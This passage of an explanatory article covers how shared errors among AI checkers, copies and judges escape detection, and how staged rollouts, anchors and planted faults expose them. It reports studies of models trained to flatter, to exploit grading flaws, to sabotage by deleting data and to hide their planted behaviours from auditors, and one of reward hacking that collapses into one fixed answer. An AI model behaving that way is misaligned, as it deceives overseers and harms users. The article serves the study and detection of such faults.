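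A checker can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *flip*. Its answers are then consistent, just as correct answers would be. When two checkers flip the same pair, they make a *shared flip*, and there is no contradiction to reveal the error.

In an example from the paper, two checkers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the shared error can be detected without an answer key. The other 4 are shared flips, in which both reject the true claim, and the method can't detect them. It therefore certifies a false agreement rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. In practice, there are also mixed cases, where one checker accepts both claims and the other flips. The contradiction proves that the first checker is wrong, but not that the second shares its error.

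The shop could ask its assistants about the claims "customers have more than 20 days to return a purchase" and "customers have 20 days or fewer". After the faulty update, every copy rejects the first claim and accepts the second. This is a shared flip, and the test misses it because the two answers are consistent. The test would work much better on an update that made the assistants agree with whatever a customer said, because they would accept both claims.

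### The best possible lower bound

No calculation on the same answers can certify more than this count. Sorting the pairs by how many of the two claims both checkers accept shows why.

- If both checkers accept both claims, there is a false agreement whichever claim is true.
- If they jointly accept exactly one claim, there is a false agreement only if that claim is the false one.
- If they jointly accept neither, there is no false agreement.

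The answers don't show which claim in each pair is true, so they fit any assignment of truth to the pairs. If the jointly accepted claim is true in every pair of the second kind, only pairs of the first kind count as false agreement, and the rate equals the certified minimum. If that claim is always false, both kinds count, and the rate is at its maximum. Narrowing this range requires labels or a further assumption.

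Suppose the checkers in the example jointly accept exactly one claim in 84 pairs and neither claim in 10. Without labels, the rate of false agreement could be anything from 6% to 90%. The upper limit is the share of pairs in which both checkers accept the same claim, so it would be 100% for two perfect checkers. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of text outputs, the median upper limit was 71–94%, depending on the dataset, while actual false agreement was 2–33%.

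The same ambiguity keeps a panel's scores from revealing its shared error. Complement pairs avoid part of it because one claim in each pair must be false.

### How much shared error the method certified

Gorbett and colleagues tried the method on their 15 open models and four datasets. They read each verdict from the model's text output (the probability it gave to answering "Yes") and from a probe of its internal activity. The table gives the share of false agreements that contradictions revealed, for one of the two types of probe.

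| How the verdict was read | Simple factual statements | Questions about a passage | Whether one text follows from another | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text output | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Text output, adjusted for yes-bias | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probe | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The first row looks impressive partly because the models tended to accept claims. A checker that accepts nearly everything will accept both claims in most pairs, contradicting itself. Each such contradiction is a real error, but an easy one to find. For the second row, the researchers raised the threshold until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did, and contradictions then revealed much less.

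After this adjustment, 8–37% of what two models both accepted on the three harder datasets was false. Without labels, the method certified that at least 2–11% was false. A team could use this minimum as a warning before relying on two checkers, but a low minimum would not mean that the checkers were safe.

The guarantee also holds only if the two statements in each pair cannot both be true. The researchers built their pairs mechanically from the structure of each dataset, but a company would have to write its own. If the shop paired "we accept returns by post" with "we accept returns in person" and both were true, accepting both would be correct, but the method would wrongly report a shared error.

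### Estimating error rates from agreement

Statisticians have long tried to infer judges' error rates from how often the judges agree. The best-known method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority verdicts. It estimates each judge's error rate against that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

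The method assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose three judges have the same error rate e on true and false claims alike. If their errors are independent, two of them disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability

2e(1 − e).

Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of claims, but any two of them are wrong together on 15%. Each is then wrong without the other on 5%, so they disagree on 10% of claims. Setting 2e(1 − e) to 0.10 gives an error rate of about 5.3%, roughly a quarter of the true rate, because the method counts most of the shared errors as correct answers.

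Gorbett and colleagues found this failure in practice. Two checkers cannot share more errors than the better one makes, so an accurate estimate of the better checker's error rate should be an upper limit on false agreement. On film reviews, actual false agreement exceeded the Dawid–Skene estimate of that limit for 51 of 78 pairs of text outputs. On simple statements, it exceeded the estimate for only 9 of 105 pairs, but a user without labels could not tell whether the estimated limit held.

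### Can a detector find the hidden ones?

Contradictions give a minimum number of shared errors, but they don't show which of the other agreed claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on both models' internal activity, using claims that both had accepted, labeled true or false. They measured how well it ranked the agreed claims using AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

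The detector averaged 0.82 on new claims from the dataset it was trained on. Its average fell to about 0.65 on datasets it had not seen, and it did worse than guessing for 67 of 428 combinations of model pair and dataset. For simple statements, reviewing the most suspicious 10% of agreed claims found 78% of the false agreements when the detector had trained on such statements, but only 38% when it had trained on the other datasets.

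A detector that used only one model's activity did as well as one that used two, and a probe trained only to separate true claims from false ones scored 0.90. The researchers found no signal specific to shared errors, so a better checker is more useful than a detector of shared errors.

A less demanding option is to rank the agreed claims by how close the less certain of the two probes came to rejecting them. This needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, and it scored 0.71 with one type of probe and 0.77 with the other. Of the 10% of claims it ranked most doubtful, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% of all agreed claims.

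### Picking the answer that judges like best

So far, the checkers have judged claims without choosing among them. But systems often generate several answers and return the one with the highest average score from a panel of checkers. An answer can score high because it is good or because the checkers err in its favor, so the answer with the highest score tends to be one that the panel overrates.

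Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on this overstatement. Let σ be the standard deviation of one judge's error, ρ the correlation between two judges' errors, and J the number of judges. As before, the panel's average has an error variance of

v = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

Let M be the largest of the panel's errors on K candidate answers. The winner is one of the candidates, so the panel cannot overrate it by more than M. If the errors average zero and follow a normal distribution, then for any positive number λ,

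exp(λE[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ K × exp(λ²v/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because exp(λM) is at most the sum of the corresponding terms for all K candidates, each of which averages exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and choosing the λ that gives the tightest limit leaves

E[M] ≤ √(2v log K).

With four judges, a correlation of 0.5 and 32 candidates, v is 0.625σ² and the limit is about 2.1σ. If one judge's typical error is half a point, the panel would overrate the winner by at most about one point on average. If the 32 answers were equally good and the panel's errors on them were independent, the average overstatement would be about 1.6σ.

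With a correlation of 0.5, the limit stays above 1.86σ however many judges are added, whereas four independent judges would have a limit of 1.32σ. In the four-judge example, the error that all four judges share accounts for 80% of the variance in the panel's average error. The search therefore favours answers that all the judges overrate, and the level of disagreement between them does not reveal the shared error.

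### Making consistency a goal

Training can put much more pressure on a check than picking one answer from 32. In a small example, Gorbett and colleagues trained some probes on both claims of each complement pair and others on only one. In seven of eight comparisons, contradictions revealed a smaller share of false agreements when the probes had trained on both claims. For one type of probe, on questions about a passage, that share fell from 20% to 5%, while shared flips rose from 50% to 73% of false agreements. A checker that learns to answer pairs consistently contradicts itself less, and a larger share of its remaining errors are flips, which contradictions can't reveal.

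There are still good reasons to train for consistency. Pres and colleagues argue that ordinary training scores each answer separately and so cannot specify how answers should relate to each other. They discuss facts as well as flattery. A model that learns "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" should then reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period, but training on the first statement alone does not guarantee that it will.

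They propose adding a score for consistency to the usual training objective. In one version, training maximises

L(θ) + λ × E[φ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, L is the ordinary objective, and φ is 0 when a group of related answers is consistent and −1 when it is not. The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. The most practical argument is that φ often needs no answer key. Checking whether two answers conflict is usually easier than writing the right answer, and a language model can do much of the checking. Pres and colleagues also hope that the habit will spread to relations that training never covered, as happened when developers trained models to follow instructions.

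In the shop, φ is 0 whether every copy answers 30 days or every copy answers 14. Only L can favour the right policy, and only if its data are right. Pres and colleagues advise combining consistency with ordinary objectives instead of optimising it alone, and they do not argue for perfectly consistent models.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Since 2025, researchers have tested a simple form of this idea in which the reward depends only on agreement, so no one has to supply the right answer. The model answers a question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards every answer that matches the majority.

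The method can work surprisingly well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that an early version raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on other competitions. Peak accuracy was about double the original model's in all three cases, and early in training accuracy rose about as fast as it did for a model rewarded for correct answers.

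On the largest collection, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400–600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement suddenly jumped. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Comparing samples would have shown excellent agreement. However, the model's divergence from its starting version jumped at the same moment, so comparing it with a reference model would have given a warning. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to choose when.

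A short calculation shows why agreement rises whether or not the majority is right. Suppose each possible answer has a score z, and that the model turns these scores into probabilities in the usual way. Let m be the most likely answer and a any other. If training rewards m, a step of size η changes the gap between their scores by

ηpₘ(1 − pₘ + pₐ),

where pₘ and pₐ are the two answers' probabilities. This is always positive, so m keeps gaining on every rival. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the result as a proposition. The most likely answer's probability approaches 1 even if the answer is wrong.

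Taking more samples does not change this. If the model prefers a wrong answer, more samples make that answer more likely to win the vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for questions with two possible answers. If a model is right 70% of the time, the majority vote is wrong at most about 7% of the time with 33 samples, and at most about 0.6% with 65. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority vote is right at most about 7% of the time with 33 samples, and at most about 0.6% with 65.

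When two answers start out almost equally likely, luck during training can decide which one wins. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. Where they continued training, none of 1,792 decided questions changed its winner. In one simulated example, the answer that began in second place won 30% of the time, so two separate runs would end with different answers 42% of the time. Comparing separately trained models could therefore expose such errors, even though copies from one run would all agree. In real networks, though, updates to the other answers can favour one of the two leading answers, so separate runs may still make the same mistake.

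### Why accuracy can rise anyway

Wilson and colleagues found that training a model on its own majority answers turned some wrong majorities into right ones, which could not happen if each question only strengthened its own majority. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on 134 hard problems left out of training. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new samples without training would have corrected.

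Their explanation is that each training step combines many questions. In the models they measured, a question's own contribution to the step accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. If wrong rewards push the model in unrelated directions, those pushes largely cancel, while the correct rewards share a direction and add up. The errors average out by the same arithmetic as in a panel of judges, but over questions rather than judges.

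Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct rewards. Suppose each reward r, which is 0 or 1, is flipped with probability ε. Its expected value becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

Training compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so the constant ε drops out. If 20% of the rewards are flipped at random, the expected update is 60% as large as with correct rewards but points in the same direction. In the experiment, the similarity between the two directions was 1.01, where 1 means identical; it slightly exceeded 1 because of a correction for sampling noise. The similarity fell to 0.29 when the same share of rewards was flipped by a common rule that penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones. When the rule flipped about 31% of rewards, the similarity became negative, so training pushed the model partly away from correct answers.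 A misconception that affects many questions could act like such a rule, although Wilson and colleagues did not test one.

The majority reward gave a direction almost identical to that of correct rewards, but the results differed. On the full set of 500 problems, training on majority answers raised single-answer accuracy by about 90% as much as correct rewards did. It raised majority-vote accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while correct rewards raised it to 84.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from single answers moving towards what a majority vote would already have given.

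Other experiments show more clearly that agreement can rise faster than accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the AIME competition. Agreement rose much faster than it did with correct rewards, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions.

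The results also depend on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of imperfect reward, including ones computed from a model's own answers. Qwen models generally improved on mathematics and science, which their original training had covered well. Llama models quickly reached high rewards but learned little that applied to new problems. Further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning let a small Llama model improve under the same rewards.

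Requiring answers to agree across different wordings of a question can also help. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the majority answer fell sharply when three Qwen models trained on their own majority answers, but it stayed stable with a method that also used reworded versions of each question. This method makes it harder to reinforce an answer that depends on one particular wording, but it doesn't help when the model gives the same wrong answer to every wording.

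### Making misbehaviour consistent

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied misbehaviour rather than wrong answers. They fine-tuned open models to create 108 versions with a known fault, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some trained the model on the answer it was most confident in, or on its own revised drafts. Others trained it to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue.

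| Planted fault | Share of training runs that reduced it |
|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour that spread from narrow training on bad advice | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | 63% |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | 50% |
| Flattery | 25% |

The flattering models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and in most runs consistency training made them do so more often. Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how stable the fault is. Training that favours agreement tends to preserve the flattering answers, which followed a rigid template of approval and praise, and to reduce attempts to exploit the grading, which varied widely.

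Part of the improvement in the other faults had little to do with consistency. When the models trained on one of their own answers per question, without selection or revision, they also exploited the grading less and behaved less harmfully on average. Flattery hardly changed in that test, but it rose by 7.8 percentage points when the models trained on their own revised drafts. This increase occurred mainly in base models. For Llama models already trained to follow instructions, the average change was close to zero.

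Earlier researchers had found that teaching a model to ignore cues such as the user's opinion reduces flattery, which is the use Pres and colleagues have in mind. In Africa and Mani's experiments, however, one method that made a model's internal activity the same with and without the cue increased flattery by 18.8 points on average. They attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. An ordinary model usually doesn't flatter when the user's opinion is absent, so copying that behaviour to other prompts helps, but their models often flattered even without the cue.

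## How can a check be set up so that a shared change shows?

Comparing copies doesn't reveal a change they all share, so one remedy is to change only some of them. Suppose the shop now runs 1,000 copies of its assistant. It is about to switch them to a newly fine-tuned version, and nobody has noticed that the new training data contain the outdated 14-day returns policy. An AI judge trained on the same data grades the answers. The shop has kept last month's assistant, which reads the same shop documents as the new one.

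A comparison usually won't reveal a fault in something both sides share, so the shop can start by listing what they share.

| Comparison | What both sides share | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with one another | Weights, fine-tune, prompt, documents | The outdated returns policy |
| Copies with the AI judge | Fine-tuning data | The same policy, which the judge marks correct |
| New version with last month's | Original weights, documents | A wrong delivery charge that both versions learned |
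| Updated copies with copies not yet updated | Everything except the update | Any fault older than the update |
| Answers with the printed terms of sale | Nothing, if no model helped to write the terms | Mistakes on matters the terms don't cover |

Comparing against last month's version could expose the returns policy before launch, but only if someone asks about returns. A trial on live copies uses customers' real questions, and the shop can measure what happens afterwards.

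### Updating a random half first

The shop installs the new fine-tune on 500 copies chosen at random and sends each customer to one of the two groups at random. If it instead updated the copies serving one country first, any difference between the groups might come from the customers there. During the trial, a change shared by all the updated copies shows up as a difference between the groups. An even split also produces the largest possible variance between copies, according to the formula for partial shifts. Disagreement alone cannot show which group changed, but the shop can tell because it knows which copies it updated.

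Most differences are less clear than 30 days versus 14. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk about Microsoft's practice, Burns says that a new model or prompt is rarely simply "working" or "broken". Some responses get better and others get worse, so a team has to measure the effect over many responses.

Suppose staff check a random sample of conversations from each group, and 2% of the old version's contain a serious error. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%, using a test at the 5% level. The number of conversations it needs from each group is

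n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)²,

or about 1,140. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% takes about 11,700 conversations per group. These must be different conversations, because 500 copies answering the same question tell the shop little more than one copy would.

Checking each topic separately can reveal a fault much sooner. If 2% of conversations concern returns and the update makes all of those wrong, the overall error rate rises from 2% to about 4%, and the shop needs the full 1,140 conversations per group to detect the change. Among conversations about returns, the rate jumps from 2% to 100%, so a handful of them would reveal the fault. Li simulated a mild decline confined to one topic. A test that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the main judge scored 30% of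 the answers, while separate tests for each topic could detect it with the same amount of scoring. However, each separate test needs a stricter threshold to limit the total risk of a false alarm.

A smaller first group exposes fewer customers to a fault but takes longer to reveal it. If ten of the 1,000 copies had the update, they would need to handle about 760 conversations to give the same 80% chance of detection, even if staff checked every conversation in the other group. By then the whole shop would have handled about 76,000 conversations, compared with 2,280 for an even split. A sensible compromise is to start with ten copies, which is enough to catch gross faults, and then move to 500. Staff who look at the results every day should use a test designed for repeated looks, such as the betting test described earlier.

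The trial cannot reveal a fault that reaches both groups, such as an error in a new returns document that all the copies read. To test the document too, the shop would have to give each group a different version of it. The trial also delays a good update for half the customers, and staff have to support both the old and updated systems while it runs.

### Keeping some copies unchanged

When the trial ends, the shop can update most of the remaining copies but leave 50 as they are. These 50 serve as a fixed baseline for spotting slow declines and for telling changes in the assistant from changes in the customers. But customers using them miss any improvements, and the 50 copies still need urgent security fixes.

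If the shop rents its model from a provider, the "unchanged" copies may change without the shop knowing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to notice this. The method is to send the model the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the method averages them over several requests from each of two periods. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

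Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed a particular change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. Hourly checks of one service cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

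The method needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, supplied them. An alarm also doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. It would give the shop a reason to test the control copies again before relying on them.

### What staged releases have caught and missed

Companies' own accounts show that a staged release works only as well as the measurements that go with it. OpenAI's small A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update found a difference, but the company mistook it for an improvement. OpenAI then said it planned to test for flattery before launches, treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, and let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers can describe problems that no test covers, but they are not a random sample, so their complaints are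 a poor guide to how common a problem is.

The three changes that affected Claude Code in 2026 also reached users at different times, but this was not a controlled trial. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts, a broader set of tests, and "soak periods" for any change that might make its models less capable. A soak period gives problems time to appear before a change is released more widely. How people use the product during that period matters as much as its length. For example, the memory bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a soak period with only short, continuous sessions would have missed it.

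After users complained about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, engineers searched for a shared fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team reran tests on successive versions of the software, on the previous two months' prompt changes and on each type of hardware, and with web search on and off. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it. Conversations also got worse as the tool repeatedly summarised them to save space. The team found several smaller problems, but no single large one that would explain a steady decline.

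The investigation also revealed a drawback of staged releases. Companies often control them with *feature flags*, switches that can turn a change on for some users and off for others. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so a fault that depends on two or three of them together can be very hard to trace. The Codex team removed more than 60 flags and set out to remove 80 more, to reduce the number of possible causes. During the investigation, OpenAI also had all its employees use the same set-up as its customers.

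One bug the Codex team found made the model switch languages mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even at 0.25%, a random sample would need about 1,200 sessions to have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

Tests can also miss a fault because the model makes up for it. Willison's blog post *Anthropic*, about three bugs that affected Claude in 2025, quotes the company as explaining that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read. A shop that plans to have staff check conversations may face similar limits.

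### Adding anchors from outside the models

In the trial, updated copies answer "14 days" and the others answer "30 days", but the shop needs an anchor to tell which is right. It could submit a test return from a dummy account on day 20 and check whether the assistant accepts it. It could count how often staff later reverse the assistant's refusals. Or it could have people compare a sample of answers with the printed terms of sale.

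Measured outcomes can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic believes that the memory bug in Claude Code also made customers use up their allowances faster, because the system had to reprocess text that it would normally have stored. Users reported this separately, and a usage meter doesn't depend on any judge's opinion of the answers. But outcomes arrive late and have many causes. A customer whose return the assistant wrongly refuses may not complain for weeks, or at all.

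Executed tests are faster, but they are useful only if some answers pass and others fail. Afrin and Shihab tried to use the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, as an anchor. Their small model failed every task, so the tests couldn't show which of its answers were better. Human labels can cover questions without executable tests, but they are expensive, and staff who have read the outdated policy will repeat its mistake.

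A clean result on a small set of anchors does not rule out a low failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random items is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is still about 5% when p is 1%, so 300 clean items are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 100 failures a day for a shop with 10,000 daily conversations. In general, n random items without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt in 100,000, it takes about 300,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of including it at least once, so testing for behaviour that rare calls for targeted prompts.

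Anchors for watching a judge need a sample size of their own. Li tested how often three set-ups detected the replacement of Gemini 3.1 Pro by the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash:

| Anchors | Re-scoring rate | Detected, assistant answers | Detected, text summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 new answers | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | One per 8 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | One per 5 | 100% | 83% |

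Both the number of anchors and the re-scoring rate changed from row to row, so the table does not show which mattered more. The largest set-up, with the main judge scoring 30% of the product's answers, cost about 64% as much as having that judge score every answer. A version at 21% of the cost of full scoring missed most declines in the product. These figures cover the judges' fees but not the human labels.

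Anchors also become less reliable over time. If the shop trains its next assistant on logged conversations that include the anchors, the assistant may learn the expected answers. It could then answer "30 days" to an anchor's exact wording and "14 days" to customers who ask in their own words. The shop should keep anchors out of its training data and write some new ones for each release. A model that gets 98% of the old anchors right but only 90% of the new ones was probably trained on the old ones, unless the new ones are harder.

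### Why two anchors are better than one

As an earlier section explained, an anchor with random mistakes makes a panel's shared error look larger than it is. Afrin and Shihab show how a second anchor can correct this. Let z be the error in the panel's average score, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the two anchors. Measured against the anchors, the panel's error appears to be z − η₁ and z − η₂. With only one anchor, the team squares z − η₁. If all the errors average zero and are unrelated, the result averages

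Var(z) + Var(η₁),

which is too large. With two anchors, the team multiplies the two measured errors instead:

(z − η₁)(z − η₂) = z² − zη₁ − zη₂ + η₁η₂.

Every term except z² averages zero, which leaves Var(z), the quantity the team wanted. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, Afrin and Shihab gave the anchors errors with variances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The estimates were 0.87, 1.12 and 1.63 with one anchor and 0.62 every time with two.

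The method fails if the errors are related. If the two anchors tend to make the same mistakes, the last term is positive and the estimate is too high. An anchor that shares the panel's mistakes is more dangerous, because the middle terms then lower the estimate and hide part of the fault. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge, rather than two closely related language models.

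Using models from different families is not enough to meet this condition. Afrin and Shihab compared two such reward models and found that the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If two anchors both measured quality and their errors were unrelated, they would not disagree systematically. The shop could use its printed terms as one anchor and its record of refunds paid as the other, as long as the assistant does not decide the refunds.

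Even a sound pair of anchors may need an impractical number of examples before it can guarantee anything. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on the error variance from m pairs of answers, where each pair responds to the same prompt. To the estimate they add an allowance for sampling error of

C₁C₂ × √(log(1/δ) / (2m)).

C₁ and C₂ are the largest differences possible within a pair when the team measures errors against each anchor, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. The team's test on real data used 80 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, with the known correct answer as one anchor and a reward model as the other. With C₁ and C₂ equal to 2 and δ at 0.025, the allowance was 0.61, but the median estimate was 0.017. The allowance was so large that none of the 855 guarantees the team calculated was tighter than the range of the scoring scale. The allowance is inversely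 proportional to the square root of m, the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

With fewer pairs, the shop can use the estimate only as a rough guide. One of the anchors in the real test was exact, so only the simulation has tested the correction with two imperfect anchors.

### Checking unanimous answers too

A shared fault appears among the answers on which copies or judges agree, but reviewers naturally look at disagreements first. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. At that rate, checking 30 randomly chosen unanimous answers has a 94% chance of finding at least one error. Measuring the error rate takes more work, since nine errors among 100 checked answers are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 5% to 16%.

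The shop can check random samples of both kinds of answer and scale up the results. Suppose that in one week its checkers agree on 9,000 answers and disagree on 1,000, and that staff review 200 of each. They find 18 errors among the agreed answers and 80 among the disputed ones. Each agreed answer in the sample stands for 45 others like it, and each disputed one for 5, so the estimated totals are

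18 × 45 = 810 and 80 × 5 = 400.

Reviewers find more than four times as many errors per hour in disputed answers as in undisputed ones, but two-thirds of all errors are in the undisputed answers. A team that reviewed only disputed answers would never learn how many errors it was missing.

At these rates, though, about 91% of the time spent on agreed answers goes into confirming that they are right. Kohli's figure comes from a single kind of task, so the shop has to measure its own rate. It should also hide the checkers' verdicts from its reviewers, who might otherwise go along with a unanimous panel.

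### Planting a fault to test the check

None of these measures shows how many faults the whole check would miss. One way to find out is to plant a known, harmless fault in every copy and see whether anyone notices. On a test system, the shop could train all 1,000 copies to claim that its gift boxes are blue when they are green, without telling the staff who run the checks. Comparing the copies with each other should not reveal the fault, but comparing them with last month's version or the product list should. If those last two comparisons miss it, similar faults are probably getting through too.

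One planted fault gives only one yes-or-no result, so the shop needs to plant several, one at a time. If the staff notice 14 out of 20, the check's detection rate is probably between 48% and 85%. Some rounds should contain no planted fault, to show how often the check raises a false alarm.

Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit this way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions as controls. An automated agent tested all five. A human auditor who did not know which was which had two hours to study the results, and identified all five correctly.

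The agent almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The harmless controls also misbehaved at times, so averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This worked even for models that committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of responses on ordinary customers' coding tasks. The controls also showed that flagging models for scoring worse than the public Sonnet 4.5 would have produced false alarms, because even the controls scored clearly worse than it did. However, Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

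Hidden behaviour is harder to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and taught them not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue.

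The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in 83–87% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations. The shop should therefore plant its test faults the way it expects real ones to arrive, such as through the fine-tuning data. It should also plant several types of fault, because different tools helped find different behaviours. Giving the investigator a set of automated test conversations raised its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on models that deferred to users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on models with a planted concern for animal welfare.

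A planted fault may also fail to appear in a model's behaviour. *AuditBench* also came with smaller models based on Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only 7 passed. If the shop's staff fail to notice the blue gift boxes, the shop should first confirm that the copies do describe them as blue.

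Planted changes of different sizes can show how sensitive a check is. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. When they deleted weights, their log probability method could reliably detect the loss of one weight in 1,024. A test with 100 algebra questions could do so only when at least one in 16 was lost, and a comparison of the models' written answers only when at least half were. All three methods were poor at detecting fine-tuning with small adapters. The shop's update might well be of that kind, so the shop should include an adapter fine-tune among its planted changes.

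Each planted fault requires a round of training and a full run of the check. The shop also has to keep the altered copies' answers out of its future training data, or its next assistant may learn the false claim that the gift boxes are blue.
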